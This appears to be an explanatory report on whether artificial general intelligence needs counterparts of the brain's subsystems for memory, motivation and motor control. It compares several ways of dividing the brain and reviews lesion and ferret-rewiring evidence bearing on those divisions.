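# Does general AI depend on the brain's evolved systems for memory, motivation and motor control?

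## What has to be judged, and the parts of the brain it concerns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine's ability to learn and carry out most of the tasks people can. Researchers do not agree on a test for it, and their forecasts of its arrival range from a couple of years to several decades. The forecasts differ partly because researchers disagree about the human brain, the only example of general intelligence that anyone can study. Language and planning depend heavily on the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Memory, motivation and motor control (the control of movement) rely heavily on structures beneath the cortex that evolved long before language. The question is whether a machine needs equivalents of these structures, and how closely they would have to match the originals.

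One camp sees the brain as a handful of subsystems, each of which does one kind of work and can be understood apart from the rest. Evolution had to build each one out of living cells, from a small genome and with limited energy. Engineers face none of those limits and need only reproduce the work each part does. On this view, AI already does the work of several parts, and the rest are engineering problems. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, gave a short version of this view in October 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* that "not all the brain parts are checked off yet".

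The opposing camp holds that each function rests on layers of molecular, cellular and network mechanisms that evolved together, so functions drawn separately on a diagram are not cleanly separated in the tissue. Remembering a face, for example, involves chemistry inside synapses as well as sleep, arousal and what the face meant to the person. On this view, a machine built from the diagram would lack whatever the diagram left out, and researchers would discover the omissions slowly, because each layer they understand exposes another. Sceptics call this slowdown the complexity brake. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Subhomoy Bakshi (2026) makes a related claim, that the body's physical limits, energy needs and sensory feedback are part of intelligence. He concedes that the strong form of the claim, that a system without a body can never reach general intelligence, goes beyond the evidence.

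A forecaster has to choose between these positions or give each a weight, because they imply different timelines. If the subsystem camp is right, the date depends on the pace of machine-learning research. Karpathy reasoned roughly this way when he called the missing pieces tractable but difficult, drew on some fifteen years of watching predictions succeed and fail, and estimated about a decade. If the mechanism camp is right, the date depends on progress in neuroscience, and a larger computer helps little until somebody knows what to run on it. The weights may also differ between functions, since a forecaster can consistently think that memory is easy to replace and dexterity is not.

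### Three questions to ask of each function

The dispute tends to run together three questions that need separate answers:

1. Does general intelligence need this function at all?
2. If it does, must a machine use the brain's algorithm, or will another do?
3. If only the brain's algorithm will do, how far down into cells and molecules must the copy go?

These are the questions of need, algorithm and depth. Their order matters because the inquiry into a function ends if AI doesn't need it or if another algorithm will do. Much of the misunderstanding in this debate comes from skipping a question. If a neuroscientist shows that lasting memories in mice depend on making new proteins, the finding concerns depth in mice. It constrains AI only if machines need lasting memory and can't get it another way. An engineer who points to a database that never forgets shows that another algorithm can store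 facts, but not that storing facts is all human memory contributes to intelligence.

The procedure also gives a way of putting numbers on the dispute. The chance that a function forces developers to copy biology in detail is a product:

P(detailed copy) = P(needed) × P(only the brain's algorithm works, if needed) × P(the copy must reach cells and molecules, if both)

With invented values of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, this comes to about 8%. But a sceptic about early AGI needs this to hold for only one function. If memory, motivation and motor control each carried an independent 8% risk, the chance that at least one of them required a detailed copy would be about 22%. Independence is doubtful, because someone who is wrong about synapses in one part of the brain is probably wrong about them elsewhere. The more strongly the three risks are correlated, the closer the combined figure is to 8%.

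### Function, algorithm, mechanism

The three questions are based on a distinction made by the vision scientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the register does and why. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill (buying nothing costs nothing, and the order of the goods makes no difference). The middle level is how it adds. It represents prices as decimal numerals, starts with the rightmost digits and carries when a column exceeds nine. The bottom level is the wires and transistors. A child who adds two numbers on paper may follow the same procedure, using neurons and a pencil instead of transistors.

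These levels can be called function (what a system achieves), algorithm (the procedure it uses) and mechanism (the physical parts that carry out the procedure). Marr described the levels as coupled "but only loosely", with a wide choice at each. For example, he and Tomaso Poggio published a procedure in 1976 for matching the images from two eyes, a step towards seeing depth. Experiments on human perception then indicated that the brain does it differently, and a procedure they published in 1979 came closer. The account of what the eyes and brain have to compute stayed the same throughout. This illustrates the subsystem camp's best general argument, that evidence of how the brain does a job is not yet evidence that the job has to be done that way.

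The hardware still constrains the choice of algorithm, even if only loosely. Marr observed that connections are easy to add in tissue, because nerve fibres grow individually and in three dimensions. A brain has around ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas in the conventional computers of his day the number of connections was comparable to the number of gates. An algorithm that suits one may need far too many resources to be practical on the other. The mechanism camp can therefore accept Marr's point that different algorithms are possible in principle, and still argue that few are practical for some functions.

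Marr's levels are harder to separate in artificial neural networks. One can read a cash register's algorithm in a manual, but a trained network's procedure exists only as the strengths of its connections, so *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on consciousness in AI, argues that Marr's bottom level combines three things: the causal structure inside a system, the functions of a living organism, and the coupling between organism and surroundings. This distinction is also useful outside the study of consciousness, because people who say that AI must go "deeper" into biology may want simulated synapses, something like hunger and metabolism, or a body that moves through a room. Evidence for one of these demands does little to support the others.

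### The parts of the brain

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and, when their combined effect is strong enough, sends an electrical pulse down its fibre. A synapse is the junction where that pulse affects the next cell. At most synapses, the sending neuron releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to send a pulse. The neurotransmitter dopamine is important in arguments about motivation. Much of learning consists of lasting changes in the strength of synapses, called synaptic plasticity.

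The table gives one function for each of the larger brain structures, though each structure does more than one thing and the boundaries between them are debatable. The last column lists the machine counterparts that Karpathy suggested to Patel.

| Part | Main work | Karpathy's counterpart, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | Perception, planning, language | The transformer, the network design behind today's language models; written-out reasoning resembles the work of the prefrontal cortex, at the front |
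| Hippocampus | Quickly forming new memories of events and places | "Not obvious" |
| Basal ganglia, including the striatum, their main input station | Selecting actions and learning habits from reward | Reinforcement learning, in part |
| Cerebellum | Correcting the timing and force of movements | Perhaps unnecessary for cognition |
| Hypothalamus | Hunger, thirst, temperature, hormones, sexual and social drives | None named |
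| Brainstem | Breathing, arousal, basic reflexes | None named |

Karpathy added that the amygdala, a small structure involved in fear and other emotions, and various "very ancient" clusters of neurons still had no counterpart in AI. He used the list to notice gaps and doubted that anyone should try to build an analogue of the brain. He matched the transformer with cortex because both seem able to learn from almost any kind of input, which is a loose resemblance in function. Adam Marblestone, a researcher who works between neuroscience and AI, told Patel that "we don't know" whether the cortex runs a single universal learning algorithm.

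The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain parts in the table into those that learn nearly everything during life (the first four rows) and mostly innate ones that steer the learning (the last two).

### How engineers train a network

An artificial neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Numbers that stand for an image or a piece of text go in; each layer of the network multiplies them by adjustable numbers, the weights, combines the results and passes them on; an answer comes out at the end. The weights start out random and the answers are useless. During training a program measures how wrong an answer is with a single number, the loss L, and works out how L would change if each weight w moved slightly. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

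w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. The program repeats this step a huge number of times. For a language model, most of the training consists of predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in human writing, and the loss is large when the model gave the true next token a low probability.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well, so it doesn't need a worked solution to copy. Karpathy gave Patel the example of a mathematics problem that the system attempts, say, a hundred times, reaching the correct answer in three. Training then raises the probability of every step in those three attempts, including the mistaken ones. He thinks this is a terrible way to learn, but better than what came before it.

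One remedy is a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave Patel an example from chess in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). A player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong without waiting for the end of the game.

Marblestone, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, divides learning systems into architectures, learning rules and training signals, such as a loss or a score. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered the first two and barely explored the third. Engineers usually supply one fairly simple signal. He thinks evolution gave the brain a great many, including signals for food, warmth, play, exploration and company. If he is right, the old structures at the bottom of the table matter to AI mainly as sources of training signals.

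### Three targets

Whether a machine needs a function depends on what the machine is for, and forecasts of "AGI" quietly assume quite different machines.

A system that does remote office work needs lasting memory. It also needs something like motivation, at least enough to stay with a task for weeks and to notice when to drop it. It needs hardly any motor control beyond moving a mouse pointer. Karpathy had this kind of system in mind, since his test was whether one would hire it as an employee or intern. In October 2025 his answer was no, partly because one could not tell a system something and count on it to remember.

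*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a target close to this one: a system that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts the tests that psychologists use on people and scores ten components at 10% each, including the ability to keep storing new information. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the ten omit six physical or sensory abilities from the psychologists' list of sixteen, so the definition excludes motor skill. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also leaves out autonomous agency and does not settle whether performance on request is enough. A system could therefore score full marks and still be a poor employee, because the tests don't cover whether it takes up work unasked.

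Choosing how to combine the scores in such a test also means judging whether general intelligence can do without an ability such as memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the ten scores because an average can hide a catastrophic gap. A system that scored 100 on nine components and zero on memory storage would average 90%. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would give it zero.

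A system that does all human work also needs the abilities that the ten-part test omits, because it has to lift patients, clear drains and feel whether a screw has gripped. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about the brain and still give dates for general AI many years apart if only one of them includes physical work such as plumbing.

The most demanding target is a machine that resembles a person. It would need fear, affection, boredom and goals of its own, simply because people have them. This target also makes the questions of algorithm and depth harder. Any algorithm that produces convincing behaviour is enough if behaviour is all someone wants, but anyone who wants a machine that actually grieves has to say which facts about brains or bodies make grief possible.

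### How contested emotion and self-generated goals remain

For the two working targets, the need for motivation is the least settled. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to compile twenty-three proposed constraints on general intelligence. His rule is to include a constraint only if any general intelligence would require it, not merely because humans happen to have it. He acknowledges that this same question of need is hard to answer from a sample of one species.

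Bakshi lists emotion and self-generated goals among seventeen "candidate" constraints that he does not examine in depth. On emotion, he cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who argued that feeling is part of how people form preferences and choose between options. Bakshi says it is debated whether a machine without emotion lacks something essential or simply has a different design. He ranks the need for self-generated goals "among the most contested questions in the field", partly because a system with persistent goals of its own would be harder to keep in line with what people want. Developers might decline to build such a system even if it worked better.

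His rule admits only what is necessary, but he leaves open whether either item is. The paper is a single-author preprint with no experiments of its own, and is more useful as a guide to what people dispute than as evidence that either item is required.

A case that Sutskever described to Patel bears differently on need and algorithm. He had read of a man who lost his emotional processing to brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever inferred that evolution may have built emotion into the human value function, and that people may need it to be effective. This is some evidence that general AI needs at least something that evaluates options. But Sutskever later said that a system without a value function can do anything it could do with one, only more slowly, which suggests that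 a machine could manage by other means.

*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two reasons to doubt the case. The damage may have harmed the man's reasoning directly, and it is hard to see how someone with no emotion could choose socks or manage money at all. If he lost some of his reasoning as well as his emotion, we can't tell which loss caused his indecision.

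## Ways to divide the brain into a few subsystems

The case of the man who took hours to choose his socks is hard to interpret partly because researchers disagree about where emotion ends and reasoning begins. Similarly, how a forecaster divides the brain affects both what they list as missing from AI and how long the list is. Researchers have divided the brain by organ, by type of learning, by what an animal inherits and what it learns, by evolutionary order and by mental ability.

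### Organs around a general learner

In 2015 Jacob Cannell posted a long essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, on the forum LessWrong. He sorts the brain into six main subsystems and compares most of them with parts of a computer:

- The cortex is a bank of general-purpose processors.
- The cerebellum is a second bank, with simpler wiring, that works mainly on movement.
- The thalamus, which lies beneath the cortex, relays signals between regions.
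- The hippocampus is something like a database.
- The amygdala and the nearby reward circuits do roughly the work of a value function.
- The basal ganglia resemble a central processor, because Cannell thinks they control which regions of cortex pass information to which.

The number of connections needed for that last job grows quickly with the number of regions. A hundred regions have 10,000 possible links between them, and a control network wired to those links in the simplest way would need 100 million connections. Cannell puts the practical limit at about that size. He expects the real wiring to be much sparser and is unsure whether the basal ganglia control each link separately.

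He claims more broadly that evolution supplied very little of what these organs end up doing. A universal learning machine, as he defines it, starts with a bias towards some models of the world, a rough way of rating outcomes, and a learning algorithm. In the brain, the genome provides the learning and reward machinery, an approximate layout and a small library of simple circuits, and the rest comes from experience. Babies, for instance, have basic taste detectors and crude preferences. Feedback from digestion and mood refines these preferences, which is how some people come to like coffee as adults.

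Cannell contrasts this with evolved modularity, a view that Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised in evolutionary psychology. They describe the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", with separate ones for tasks such as recognising faces, foraging, choosing a mate and watching for predators. Both sides accept that adults have specialised circuits, but they disagree about how much of the specialised know-how comes from the genome rather than from learning. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, an engineer may have to rediscover a great many programs one at a time, whereas Cannell's view implies that one good learner could acquire most of them.

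Cannell's best argument is that the genome is far too small to list every connection in a human brain. A genome can do this for a brain of a thousand neurons or fewer, but by his figures a human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, so the genome has to describe a region once and repeat the pattern. This rules out inheriting a detailed wiring plan, but not innate knowledge that a short rule can generate, and it is hard to say how much knowledge that might be.

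Cannell also relies on experiments in which one sense took over cortex that normally serves another, and on the success of deep learning. The evidence from deep learning is weaker than he suggests. An artificial network that learns to see shows that a general learner can acquire vision, but the brain may still do it differently. A critic in the comments pointed out that translation systems of the time needed millions of sentence pairs and still performed worse than human translators. People need far fewer examples, which suggests that they start with stronger biases than Cannell allows. Language models have since become much more capable, but the objection still applies because they train on vastly more text than any child hears. The critic added that many newborn mammals show complex behaviour from birth. Cannell replied that animals with small brains and short lives have less to gain from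 learning, so they rely more on innate circuits.

On this division, general AI mostly still needs larger networks and experience. Cannell noted in 2015 that a single graphics chip could run a network of about 10 million neurons and 10 billion synapses, a ten-thousandth of the brain's number of each. He thought general AI could arrive around when networks matched the brain's computing power, provided somebody trained them in the right surroundings.

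### Three kinds of teaching signal

The neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed a different division in 1999. He assigned one type of learning to each of three structures, according to the signal that trains it.

In his scheme, the cortex does unsupervised learning. It finds regularities in its inputs without feedback, such as certain edges that tend to occur together. The basal ganglia do reinforcement learning. They receive a dopamine signal that amounts to a single number, which indicates whether things went better or worse than expected but not which action would have been better. The cerebellum does supervised learning. Fibres from the inferior olive, a part of the brainstem, carry error signals to it that are specific enough to correct a particular movement, for example by indicating that the hand went too far to the left.

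Doya's scheme fits the finding, which Marblestone recalls in *Asterisk*, that the activity of some dopamine neurons closely resembles a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before. The scheme is also encouraging for engineers because they already have algorithms for all three types of learning. If Doya's division is right, they mainly have to combine these algorithms in one system that keeps learning as it works.

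But the boundaries between these types of learning are not entirely firm. Training a language model on raw text can be called unsupervised, but the next token serves as the correct answer at every step, as in supervised learning. Many theories of the cortex similarly describe a circuit that predicts its own input and learns from its mistakes. Doya's three-way scheme also leaves out the hippocampus and doesn't explain where the reward signal comes from.

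### Learning and steering

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, which is the source of that signal. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia, and he estimates that it makes up over 90% of the human brain by volume. These structures learn "from scratch", meaning that their early output is useless to the animal and becomes useful through learning during life. Their learning algorithms and overall layout are still innate. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has mostly innate content. It runs reflexes and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other teaching signals.

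The volume estimate measures how much tissue learns, which may be a poor guide to how much evolved design each part contains. A large region can repeat one pattern many times, while a small one may contain hundreds of different circuits. Surveys of the mouse brain provide some evidence for this, since a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types are in the steering regions.

Marblestone proposed in 2016, with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, that different signals might train different parts of the cortex. He later adopted Byrnes's terms, and in *Asterisk* he uses Byrnes's division to explain how similar learning machinery produces such different animals. In his account, young squirrels pay attention to acorns and learn to bury nuts, while human babies pay attention to faces and voices and learn to talk. He accepts that the theory is "far from validated in its details".

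Cannell and Byrnes agree that most of the brain learns, but they disagree about the rest. Cannell treats the innate core as small and simple, and says that data matters most in the end. Byrnes and Marblestone think the innate part determines what the learner gets out of its data, so a developer who leaves it out may get a capable learner that learns the wrong things.

Byrnes thinks general intelligence probably needs a steering subsystem that supplies a drive like curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps an inborn tendency to attend to people and language. He sees no need to copy hunger, disgust or the social instincts. That would leave developers to build a fairly small steering subsystem and a better learner, one that plans with a model of the world and keeps updating its knowledge. Marblestone notes that many AI researchers dispute the need for a new learner, because a large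 enough language model might already contain enough knowledge and predict well enough.

### One burn, three divisions

Suppose a small child touches a hot stove, snatches her hand away and cries. A week later she sees the stove, avoids the burner and reaches around it for a biscuit. The table shows which part of the brain handles each step under each division. These assignments are this report's inferences from what Cannell, Doya and Byrnes each wrote about the parts.

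| Part of the episode | Cannell | Doya | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a stove | Cortex | Cortex, by unsupervised learning | Learning subsystem |
| Registering the burn as bad | Amygdala and reward circuits | Outside the scheme | Steering subsystem |
| Remembering where it happened | Hippocampus | Outside the scheme | Learning subsystem |
| Not touching the ring again | Basal ganglia | Basal ganglia, by reinforcement learning | Learning subsystem, trained by a steering signal |
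| Reaching smoothly around it | Cerebellum and cortex | Cerebellum, by supervised learning | Learning subsystem |

The snatching away is missing because the withdrawal reflex runs largely through the spinal cord, which is outside the brain. Byrnes would count the reflex as part of the innate machinery. It hardly matters for Doya's and Cannell's schemes, which concern learning.

Engineers who wanted a robot to learn the same lesson would start differently depending on whose division they followed. Those following Doya would attach a heat sensor to a reinforcement learner and treat a high reading as a penalty. Those following Byrnes would ask which signals to build into the robot from the start, because nothing in the learner makes heat bad. They would also need a way for the robot to link an innate pain signal to its learned idea of a stove, a problem that Cannell's and Doya's lists don't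 highlight. Engineers following Cannell would also work on a memory for single events.

The need for that memory shows up in a little arithmetic. A simple reinforcement learner keeps an expected value V for each action and adjusts it after every outcome:

V ← V + α · (reward − V)

Suppose V starts at 0, a burn counts as −10, and the learning rate α is 0.1. After one burn, the learner expects −1 from touching the ring, and after ten it expects about −6.5. Most children learn to avoid the ring in fewer than ten burns. Raising α would speed up learning, but the learner's other judgements would then also swing after a single lucky or unlucky result. A separate record of the burn avoids this, as does an innate rule that speeds up learning after pain. Doya's division assigns the problem to the basal ganglia, whereas Cannell's and Byrnes's give reason to look for part of the answer elsewhere.

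### From worms to speech

Avoiding heat is far older than stoves. Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, starts there and describes five steps by which the human brain evolved, each a new general capability with many uses:

1. **Steering**, in the earliest animals with a left and a right side. Their sensory neurons sorted stimuli into good and bad, and the animal turned towards one and away from the other. Experience could alter the sorting, so that pain in bright light made light something to avoid.
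2. **Reinforcing**, in early vertebrates. With the basal ganglia and other new structures, they could learn by trial and error from reward prediction errors, and could learn from the absence of something they expected.
3. **Simulating**, in early mammals. The neocortex, which is most of what we call the cortex, let an animal pause and play out an action before taking it.
4. **Mentalizing**, in early primates. New areas of cortex modelled the animal's own mind and, by extension, the minds of others.
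5. **Speaking**, in early humans, which Bennett traces to changed connections along a bundle of nerve fibres called the arcuate fasciculus.

trevorklee, in *Thoughts on A Brief History of Intelligence*, a review of Bennett's later book, lists a living animal for the highest step each can reach: a nematode worm, a goldfish, a rat, a chimpanzee and a person. The worm and the goldfish are simple learners, which change their behaviour with experience but have no rich model of the world. The path to general intelligence runs from them through the rat's ability to try things out in its head.

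Bennett holds that each step was possible only because of the one before. Simulation, for instance, reuses the spatial maps of earlier vertebrates and trains their basal ganglia on imagined events. This is plausible for evolution, which can only modify what already exists. AI has already departed from this order in one respect, because language models became fluent without first steering a body or learning by trial and error as a fish does. They did learn from the writing of people whose ancestors had been through all five steps, so they may have acquired some results of the earlier steps indirectly. Bennett offers the scheme as a first approximation rather than a full theory.

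How much remains to be built depends on how the later steps differ. trevorklee thinks evolution mostly added more of the same cortical circuit, much as developers improved language models by making them bigger. Bennett's paper partly supports this, since he thinks the primate areas run the same computation as older cortex on different inputs. But new inputs require new wiring, and his second step required entirely new structures. trevorklee also thinks today's AI pursues rewards its developers chose and has no motivation of its own, and that size alone might not fill this gap.

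In *Beyond scaling*, Werbos and Wack (2026) argue that scaling up existing designs is not enough. Paul Werbos developed backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight in a neural network affects its error, and David Wack is a radiology researcher at the University at Buffalo. They rank brain architectures in four levels: rodent, primate, human and cetacean (whales and dolphins). They argue that each transition between levels required a new design for sending feedback through the brain and a new way to meet its energy needs.

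Some of Werbos and Wack's evidence concerns how much long-range wiring a brain needs as it gains neurons. In rodents, the volume of this wiring grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 2.01, so doubling the neurons quadruples the wiring. In primates the exponent is about 1.08, so the wiring only slightly more than doubles. For the step to humans, they cite measurements of one type of neuron in ten mammal species. In nine of them, larger neurons have more ion channels (the pores that carry electrical signals) per unit of membrane, in a fixed proportion. Human neurons have far fewer than this rule predicts and so use less energy. Werbos and Wack suggest that the energy saved may go to long-range connections.

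The measurements support a real difference in human cells, but the link to intelligence is conjecture, and the journal published the article as a perspective. Bennett also gives new wiring a large role, so the clearest disagreement is over whether the last step to humans needed a change in the neurons themselves. Even if it did, the change was needed because energy inside a skull is scarce. Werbos and Wack point out that a data centre has its own communication and energy demands, but it can meet them in other ways. They are less convincing when they place most current AI at the rodent level, where an animal learns only from its own experience, because language models learn mainly from text that people wrote.

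### A list of mental abilities

Another approach starts from what an intelligent adult can do instead of from anatomy. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues published in October 2025, lists ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built that theory over more than a century by giving people many tests and looking for groups of scores that rise and fall together. The scores below are out of ten.

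| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the project's website still listed only these two models. The 57% score is for a system from August 2025, so it probably understates what newer systems can do.

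The list is hard to rig. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that psychologists fixed its structure before the argument about AGI began, so a developer can't pass by excelling at a favourable selection of tasks. The list's origin in tests that compare people also explains some of its omissions, since such tests pick up abilities on which people differ. Nearly everyone gets hungry, seeks company and loses interest in dull things, so these drives would hardly show up in the scores however much intelligence depends on them. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors". That choice treats skilled movement as a matter of equipment, though the system controlling a hand also has a hard problem to solve. Their closest test to movement measures how quickly and accurately a system moves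 a pointer on a screen.

Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, used the scores to estimate the remaining work. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sorted advances into ordinary engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models, and shifts as large as the arrival of pretrained transformers. They expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except long-term memory storage, which they thought needed one breakthrough of the second kind. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. His forecast excludes physical tasks. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in it.

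A low score doesn't always show which ability is weak. On a visual reasoning test, the leading models of 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text instead of images. Khoja and Hiscott concluded that the models were limited more by their vision than by their reasoning. The choice of abilities is also debatable. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, used psychology and neuroscience to develop their own taxonomy of ten cognitive faculties, and the company opened a public competition to build tests for it.

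### Counting a named part as a solved one

To count a part in any of these divisions as solved, somebody has to show that a known algorithm performs its function well enough for the machine in question. Finding software with a matching label, such as a database for the hippocampus, doesn't show this, because the label only names a function, in Marr's sense.

This mistake is easiest to make with memory. When a chatbot recalls what its user typed an hour ago, it is usually using text still in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. The ten-ability list calls this working memory, but it can make the chatbot seem to have the part labelled "memory". Khoja and Hiscott warn that a long window can give a false impression of long-term memory, and that this impression breaks down over weeks or months. GPT-5 scored zero for storage despite its long window.

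A single name can also cover several jobs. "Vision", for example, covers at least two systems in the brain. The visual cortex learns what stoves and faces look like. The superior colliculus, in the brainstem, is mostly innate and responds quickly to movement and threats, and Marblestone thinks it also helps to produce teaching signals. An image classifier does some of the visual cortex's work but none of the superior colliculus's. Conversely, no AI system has a part called a thalamus, but it may not need that dedicated relay, because a computer can copy a number from anywhere to anywhere.

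These mistakes change forecasts, because people tend to count the parts still missing. Suppose a forecaster gives each missing part an independent 80% chance of being ready by some date. The chance that all of them are ready is 80% with one part missing, 51% with three and 33% with five. But the same gap can appear as one part or several. A machine that can't tell good outcomes from bad lacks a value function in Cannell's terms, a reward signal in Doya's and most of a steering subsystem in Byrnes's. A forecaster who combined the three lists would count that gap three times.

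## Testing the divisions against injuries, rewiring and cell types

A forecaster must know which boundaries in the brain are real to avoid counting one gap three times. Each proposed division depends on claims that evidence could disprove. Cannell's requires a cortex that can learn almost any job, and Byrnes's requires the innate machinery to be concentrated in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Both assume that a researcher can describe one part of the brain without describing all the others.

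### What damage can show

Much of what neurologists know about the brain's parts comes from seeing what people can no longer do after a stroke, an injury or surgery. Suppose someone with damage in one region can't recognise faces but can still recognise cups and chairs. Neurologists call this a single dissociation. It suggests that the brain has separate machinery for recognising faces, but faces may also be harder to recognise because they look more alike than cups and chairs do. If a single system did both jobs, and needed 80% of its capacity for faces but 50% for objects, an injury that left it with 60% would abolish face recognition and spare object recognition.

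A double dissociation rules out this explanation. It requires another patient, with different damage, who recognises faces but not objects. Neurologists have seen such patients, though rarely. If faces always take more of the shared capacity, no amount of damage to it can produce both patterns. After surgery, the patient H.M. could learn new movements but not remember new events, which on its own is only a single dissociation.

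Even a double dissociation can mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. It has 3,510 transistors and ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, then disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others.

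Some of the 385 transistors stopped only one game when disabled. If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the two results make a double dissociation. Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits, and the games happen to use those circuits differently. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that each game had its own part.

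The chip does have separate parts, including registers that hold numbers and a unit that does arithmetic. The experiment missed them because starting a game uses so many of them at once. Jonas and Kording think the results would have meant more if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as addition, while they removed transistors. Neuroscientists have the same problem, since it is very hard to find a task that makes an animal use only one kind of computation.

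The study is therefore not evidence that the brain lacks separate parts. It also concerns much finer damage than most patients have. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an essay from 2014, describes an imaginary neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. She picks out the few with a fault only in their display and finds that the damage overlaps at the video card. She is right that the display needs the card, but she still doesn't know how the card works. A stroke is more like a hammer blow than the loss of one transistor. Jonas and Kording accept that removing a whole graphics chip might separate functions roughly, and they warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains. Unlike chips, brains can also reorganise after an injury.

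Damage to a region is thus fairly good evidence that a person needs it for some task, but poor evidence of what it computes, which an engineer must know to replace it. Cannell ran into this limit when he argued for a general-purpose cortex by pointing out that rabbits without a cortex still move fairly well, whereas large primates depend on theirs almost completely. A commenter on his essay correctly replied that this shows only that some species rely on the cortex more than others.

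### Sending sight to the auditory cortex

Rewiring experiments leave the tissue in place and change the signals that reach it, so they test Cannell's claim more directly. If the cortex is a general learner, a piece of it that normally handles sound should learn to handle vision when it receives signals from the eyes.

Surgeons can reroute signals from the eye to the auditory cortex in ferrets, which are born with much of their wiring unfinished. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the operation. The surgeon damages the superior colliculus, where many fibres from the eye normally end, and cuts the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the eye then grow into the auditory thalamus, which passes their signals to the auditory cortex. A similar operation in hamsters sends visual signals to the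 part of the thalamus that relays touch.

To find out how ferrets perceived these signals, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, rewired one hemisphere of each animal and left the other intact. As Mind Hacks (2006) explains in *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard*, the researchers trained the ferrets to go to one side when they heard a sound and to the other when a light was shown to the normal hemisphere. They then showed a light to the rewired hemisphere. If activity in the auditory cortex always seemed like sound to the ferrets, they would have gone to the side for sounds, but they went to the side for lights.

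The researchers also checked which pathway the ferrets were using. After they destroyed the part of the thalamus that normally relays visual signals, the animals could still tell lights from sounds. When they destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals stopped responding to lights as lights.

The rewired auditory cortex worked as a visual cortex, but less well than a normal one. In earlier recordings, its cells responded more weakly than normal visual cells and to larger patches of the visual scene, which implies coarser vision. Still, many of them preferred lines at a particular angle or movement in a particular direction, as cells in the visual cortex do. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that cells with the same preferred angle sat together in groups, as in normal visual cortex, although the overall map was less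 orderly. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, found that rewiring changed the links between the two hemispheres but not the projections from thalamus to cortex.

Cannell called this kind of evidence decisive against evolved modularity, at least for the cortex. His critic objected that rewired cortex works less well than the original, and that the brain may learn to forward the signals to the original visual areas, which are still there. Cannell answered that researchers had recorded visual activity in the auditory cortex itself.

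The recordings answer the second objection better than the loss of vision after the auditory cortex was destroyed, because destroying either a relay or a processor would stop the signal. A mere relay would be unlikely to sort lines by angle. The objection about quality remains, but it doesn't favour either side, because the operation may deliver a poorer signal than a normal optic pathway does, or the auditory cortex may have inherited settings that suit sound.

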